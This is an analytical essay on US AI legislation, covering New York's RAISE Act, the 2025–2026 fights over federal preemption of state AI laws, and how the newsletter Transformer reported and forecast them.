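The New York State Senate text counted only the cost of a model's final training run, at average published cloud prices, and excluded experiments and failed attempts. A company with no revenue that spent $150 million on computing for one final run of more than 10^26 operations would have been a large developer. It would have had to publish a safety and security protocol, report incidents within 72 hours and obey the release ban, and could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation.

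But if it spent $60 million on experiments and $90 million on the final run, its model fell below the $100 million threshold and the company had no duties. Two final runs at $75 million each would have had the same result, because a model's cost counted toward the company's total only if that model passed $100 million on its own.

Under Hochul's proposal, the company would have escaped the main duties however it had spent the money, because it had no revenue.

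The final law covers models based on the amount of computing used to train them, including later fine-tuning, rather than the cost of training. If the company's model passed 10^26 operations, the company would have to publish a short transparency report at release, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not have to publish a safety framework. DWT lists the fines among the provisions for all frontier developers, but the section on violations in the New York State Senate text lets the attorney general seek them only from large ones, so the company would face no fine under that section for hiding an incident. A parent with enough revenue would make the company a large developer, because the revenue of affiliates counts toward the $500 million threshold.

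The original definitions also undercut a claim in Lapowsky's article. Her sources objected that Hochul had dropped a provision on knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. They said it would have kept companies such as China's DeepSeek under New York's rules, and one complained that the governor's office had "let China off the hook". The provision treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its final run cost more than $5 million. But a developer had no duties until it had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models, so a company that had cheaply distilled one or two models would have been exempt anyway.

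### Bores and Wiener run for Congress

In October 2025, Bores announced that he was running for the US House of Representatives in Manhattan, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, announced that he was running in San Francisco. Transformer led its briefing *The AI midterms have already begun* with their campaigns. The briefing is credited to Hashim and Jackson, and is the only piece discussed here about the RAISE Act's politics that carries Jackson's byline. Hashim alone signed the lead item, so its predictions are his.

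He called the two candidates "AI safety champions" and expected the industry's new super PACs to make examples of them. He also thought they had an advantage, because many people who worry about AI safety are wealthy and willing to donate. Bores had raised $1.2 million on his first day. Hashim thought the campaigns would show whether a candidate running on AI safety would "get crushed by tech company money" or find valuable grassroots support.

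Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, by 39% to 35%. According to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026), Think Big, a super PAC linked to OpenAI, spent roughly $8 million against him. But super PACs linked to Anthropic, and another funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, spent around $18 million to support him.

The loss is also weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act. Lasher had the support of Hochul and retiring congressman Jerry Nadler, and the New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* lists him first among the bill's co-sponsors. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children.

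Hashim had written that the June primaries were "what matters" because both seats were safely Democratic. This was true of New York but not of California, where the top two primary candidates advance to the general election even if they belong to the same party. Wiener led in June with 41% to about 29% for Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor, as Rodríguez (2026) reported in *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District*, so he faced her again in November. Nancy Pelosi, who was giving up the seat, endorsed Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). But Wiener won and will take the seat in January 2027.

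## Attempts in Washington to override state AI laws

Shakeel Hashim wrote most of Transformer's analysis of federal preemption and was covering the subject before Jackson arrived. In the first half of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans put the moratorium in that year's budget reconciliation bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. Most other bills need 60 votes, because a minority can otherwise block them. But the Byrd rule keeps provisions that have little to do with federal spending or revenue out of reconciliation bills, and a ban on enforcing state AI laws plainly risked breaking that rule.

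In early June, as Transformer reported, the Senate Commerce Committee tried to solve this by linking the moratorium to broadband money. States would have to comply if they wanted funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which helps pay for internet connections in poorly served areas. Hashim quoted Gabriel Weil, a law professor who had been following the provision closely. Weil called the new funding "a fig leaf" and thought the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, would probably reject this version too. He also pointed out to Hashim that Senator Ed Markey had found the original moratorium still in the text alongside the funding condition.

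The populist Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene and the progressive Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren both opposed the moratorium. A group of 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans, asked Congress to drop it. Hashim wondered whether its sponsors "may ultimately come to regret having proposed the moratorium", because it was helping to build new coalitions against them. He returned to this idea several times over the next year.

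On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That was two months before Jackson joined Transformer. Preemption was probably less unpopular among senators than the margin suggests, since some of the moratorium's supporters must have voted to remove it.

### Cruz's bill and the proposed deal

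Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried again in September. In a new plan for AI policy, he called for preventing "burdensome state AI regulations", but the accompanying bill, the SANDBOX Act, covered only federal rules. As Hashim explained in Transformer, a company could ask a federal agency to waive a rule if it described the risks, said how it would reduce them and argued that the benefits outweighed them. The director of the White House science office could overrule an agency that refused. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total.

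Hashim liked the bill's requirements for risk assessment and transparency, and he accepted that old rules in fields such as healthcare could hold back useful products. But he thought the waivers were too long for such a fast-moving technology. Few federal rules then applied to frontier developers, so the bill would have made little difference to them at first. It would have mattered much more if Congress had later replaced state safety laws with federal ones, because companies could have sought waivers from the federal laws too.

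By October, some people who worried about AI safety were asking whether to accept preemption in return for federal regulation. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, and Anton Leicht, a policy writer who is now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thought they should quickly accept broad preemption in return for federal rules on frontier AI, even if that meant abandoning allies in other campaigns. Leicht expected safety advocates to have less to bargain with each year, because concerns about children and jobs would drown out concerns about frontier models, and the industry's super PACs would frighten politicians.

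In a signed item in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, Hashim called this "a terrible idea". He argued that the deal couldn't pass, because a future attempt would probably need 60 Senate votes and the moratorium hadn't attracted 50. Democrats would demand exceptions for issues such as child safety, and each exception would lose Republican votes. He also thought that safety advocates who betrayed their allies would struggle to find new ones, and that they would need allies more than ever if frontier safety was about to lose public attention, as Leicht predicted.

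Hashim proposed a smaller bargain. Congress would pass transparency rules for frontier developers, give the government's AI testing center a firm legal basis and perhaps require testing. In exchange, it would preempt state laws only on those issues.

### The leaked order and the defense bill

In November, Hashim obtained a draft executive order on state AI laws. The Information, Reuters and Semafor had already reported on the draft, but Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* was the first to publish the full text. This may be Transformer's most useful contribution to coverage of preemption, since readers could check other people's descriptions against the document.

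The draft would have created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws in court, partly by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Hashim pointed out that this argument closely resembled an idea Andreessen Horowitz had published in September, and Tech Policy Press' *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* credited him with the observation. The resemblance suggests that the firm influenced the draft but doesn't prove it, because lawyers have long used the same argument against many kinds of state laws.

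Meanwhile, Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted preemption, and Scalise pushed to put it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress passes this defense bill every year, so an unpopular provision has a better chance there than in a bill of its own. Trump endorsed the idea. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that on December 2 Scalise conceded the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, though he added that Republicans were looking at other places.

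Trump signed the executive order nine days later. The White House had apparently paused it after the leak, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

### What the order can and can't do

A president can't repeal a state law, so the order works indirectly. It set up the task force to sue states, started a review to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that have them. That funding includes BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. MLex (2025) reported that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had called a draft of the order "obvious overreach" because the Senate had just rejected preemption tied to broadband money.

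A more basic difficulty for the lawsuits is that there was hardly any federal law on frontier AI in December 2025. A court can block a state law that conflicts with valid federal law or with the Constitution, so the lawsuits have to rely mainly on other arguments, such as the one about interstate commerce. Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against it or burden it excessively, but this limit is weaker than it may sound. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on the sale of pork, although most of the affected farms were in other states.

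The order also envisions federal standards for reporting and disclosure, according to Skadden's *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation* (2025), which predicted long litigation. An agency's rules can override state law only within the powers Congress has given the agency. Congress could override all the state laws at once, replace them with federal duties and penalties, and attach new conditions to federal money.

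States kept passing AI laws after Trump signed the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later. In May 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, had asked him to veto it.

### Hashim's argument and the case for preemption

After Scalise gave up on the defense bill, Hashim argued in Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* that Scalise, Cruz and their industry allies had twice sought preemption without a meaningful federal standard. Each attempt, he wrote, had united child-safety groups, Trump supporters such as Steve Bannon, AI safety advocates and the left against them. They may have intended to negotiate, but their opening offer had lost them the chance to do so.

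He concluded from this that preemption without a federal substitute was "dead in the water" and that the industry would have to concede far more next time. He saw signs that it was already making concessions. Nathan Leamer, who runs a group financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had endorsed a framework that Hashim thought the industry would have considered too broad six months earlier. AI was also becoming less popular, which would make politicians warier of helping AI companies.

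Hashim predicted that Trump, having backed a losing cause, would "doubtless be wary" of advice from people like Leamer, but Trump soon signed an order that gave them much of what a president could give without Congress.

Hashim's article is about political strategy and barely discusses whether preemption would be good policy. He granted that "almost everyone agrees" federal regulation is preferable to state regulation, but he didn't explain why supporters of preemption think it is urgent. They have three good arguments.

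The most familiar argument for preemption concerns the cost of compliance. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. A company selling one product across the country has to work out which of these laws apply to it, and a startup can't spread its legal fees over billions of dollars in revenue. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But as Broadband Breakfast points out, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. More than 90% of the estimate therefore depends on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and what faster adoption is worth.

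There is also a democratic argument for federal preemption. A developer usually trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so the strictest large state can set the rules for the whole country. Texans must then live with decisions made by California legislators they can't vote out. The risks also cross state lines, as Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote in Bloomberg Law's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

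The last argument is about China. Trump's order described burdensome state laws as a threat to the innovation needed for global leadership in AI. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in an unsigned entry that tests by Neo Research, an AI safety group in Asia, put a leading model from China's DeepSeek roughly three to six months behind the Western frontier in general capabilities. If the American lead is that small, a rule that delayed releases by a few months could erase most of it.

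These arguments are weaker against the frontier safety laws than against state AI laws in general. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act are so alike that they barely form a patchwork. They place their main duties on a handful of very large companies, and neither requires a company to delay a model. The cost argument is stronger against laws that reach thousands of smaller businesses. All three arguments support a single national standard better than they support the moratorium Congress had rejected, which would have set no standard.

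### Jackson's predictions

Jackson has written little about federal attempts to override state AI laws. In January 2026 he signed three entries in Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026), but none of the three concerns preemption or state law.

He thought a crash in AI investment was "highly likely" because companies' valuations were far out of proportion to their revenues. OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $830 billion, about 40 times its annualized revenue. He warned that a crash would hurt people far outside the industry, since tech companies had used special financing vehicles, funded by Wall Street, to move more than $120 billion of data center spending off their balance sheets. He also predicted that "world models", systems with an internal model of how their surroundings behave, would get attention alongside large language models.

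The crash had not happened by August. That month, Amazon became the fifth company to pass $3 trillion in market value, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*. Jackson separated the finances from the technology, and described progress in AI as "both impressive and terrifying".

### What Congress offered in 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed preemption in any form, but the terms on offer had changed a great deal.

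| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal rules in return | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | None | Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025 |
| Defense bill, 2025 | Preemption | No meaningful standard, according to Hashim | Scalise gave up in December 2025 |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Preemption of laws that impose "undue burdens" | A "minimally burdensome national standard" | A set of recommendations to Congress, not a law |
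| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Three-year preemption of laws on the development of models | Transparency rules and independent audits | Sponsors reworked its frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | As introduced, a ban on new state duties in three areas; as revised, stricter state laws survive | Transparency rules, independent audits and incident reporting | Not passed; sponsors are rewriting it |

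The White House framework only partly fits Hashim's prediction. Its seven priorities begin with protecting children, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. It would also leave states some authority, and Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* called it "more nuanced than simple blanket preemption". These were concessions to groups that had helped defeat the moratorium, but the administration still wanted light regulation of AI development.

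The larger change came from Illinois, where the House unanimously passed SB 315 in the last week of May. The bill combines the transparency rules of SB 53 and the RAISE Act with outside audits like those California's legislators had dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, while the American Innovators Network opposed it. Governor JB Pritzker confirmed he would sign it, and in July OpenAI's Chris Lehane counted Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws.

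Hashim argued in Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that every stronger state law increases the concessions needed for a federal deal. He wrote that outside audits were now "the new table stakes". His only interviewee on the subject was Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who said that advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". Hashim disclosed that Wisor's group had backed the bill, but interviewing a supporter of preemption might have tested his argument.

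Eight days after the Illinois vote, Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page draft of their Great American AI Act, which included audits. The Illinois bill may have influenced them while it was still moving through the legislature, but the vote itself can't have prompted the audits, because a bill that long takes more than eight days to write.

Hashim called the draft "the best, most serious AI safety bill yet". SB 315 has auditors check whether a company is keeping its promises, and the draft would also have had them judge whether those promises were enough to prevent a catastrophe. He read the draft as letting companies ignore the auditors' advice, but an aide to Trahan told him that the final bill would make that advice binding.

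In exchange, the bill would have preempted state regulation of AI model development for three years, though states could still have regulated deployment. Hashim reported that critics feared this would also override some child-safety laws, and he noted that it would stop states from making their frontier laws stricter. The deal was close to one he had recommended in October, but this time he didn't say whether safety advocates should accept it. He described Leicht's view that the country urgently needed to start building federal oversight, then predicted that opposition from House Democrats and doubts among Republican leaders would probably prevent the bill from passing.

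Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, was more decisive. He also considered the proposal the best federal one so far on frontier safety, but he judged it harmful on balance as written because its preemption was so broad. He attributed the change in Washington to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, which led Trump administration officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI to take them seriously. Hashim's account of overconfident lobbyists explains why the moratorium failed, but Mythos may better explain why Republicans were willing to discuss audits in 2026. Frontier safety was also gaining attention rather than losing it, which undermines Leicht's forecast.

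Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23, with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 53. A new under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules, license the auditors and receive incident reports. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident even if no one is hurt, which makes the bill clearly stronger than SB 53 in that respect. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable under the bill.

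As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. That is a much bigger concession than Hashim had predicted, and the industry may not accept it, because companies would still have to follow different rules in different states. In July, Trahan's office had published praise for the bill from nine organizations, but CCIA was not one of them.

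Obernolte had wanted a committee vote in September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by the middle of that month. At the end of November, Trahan had still not released the full text of the revision. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority.
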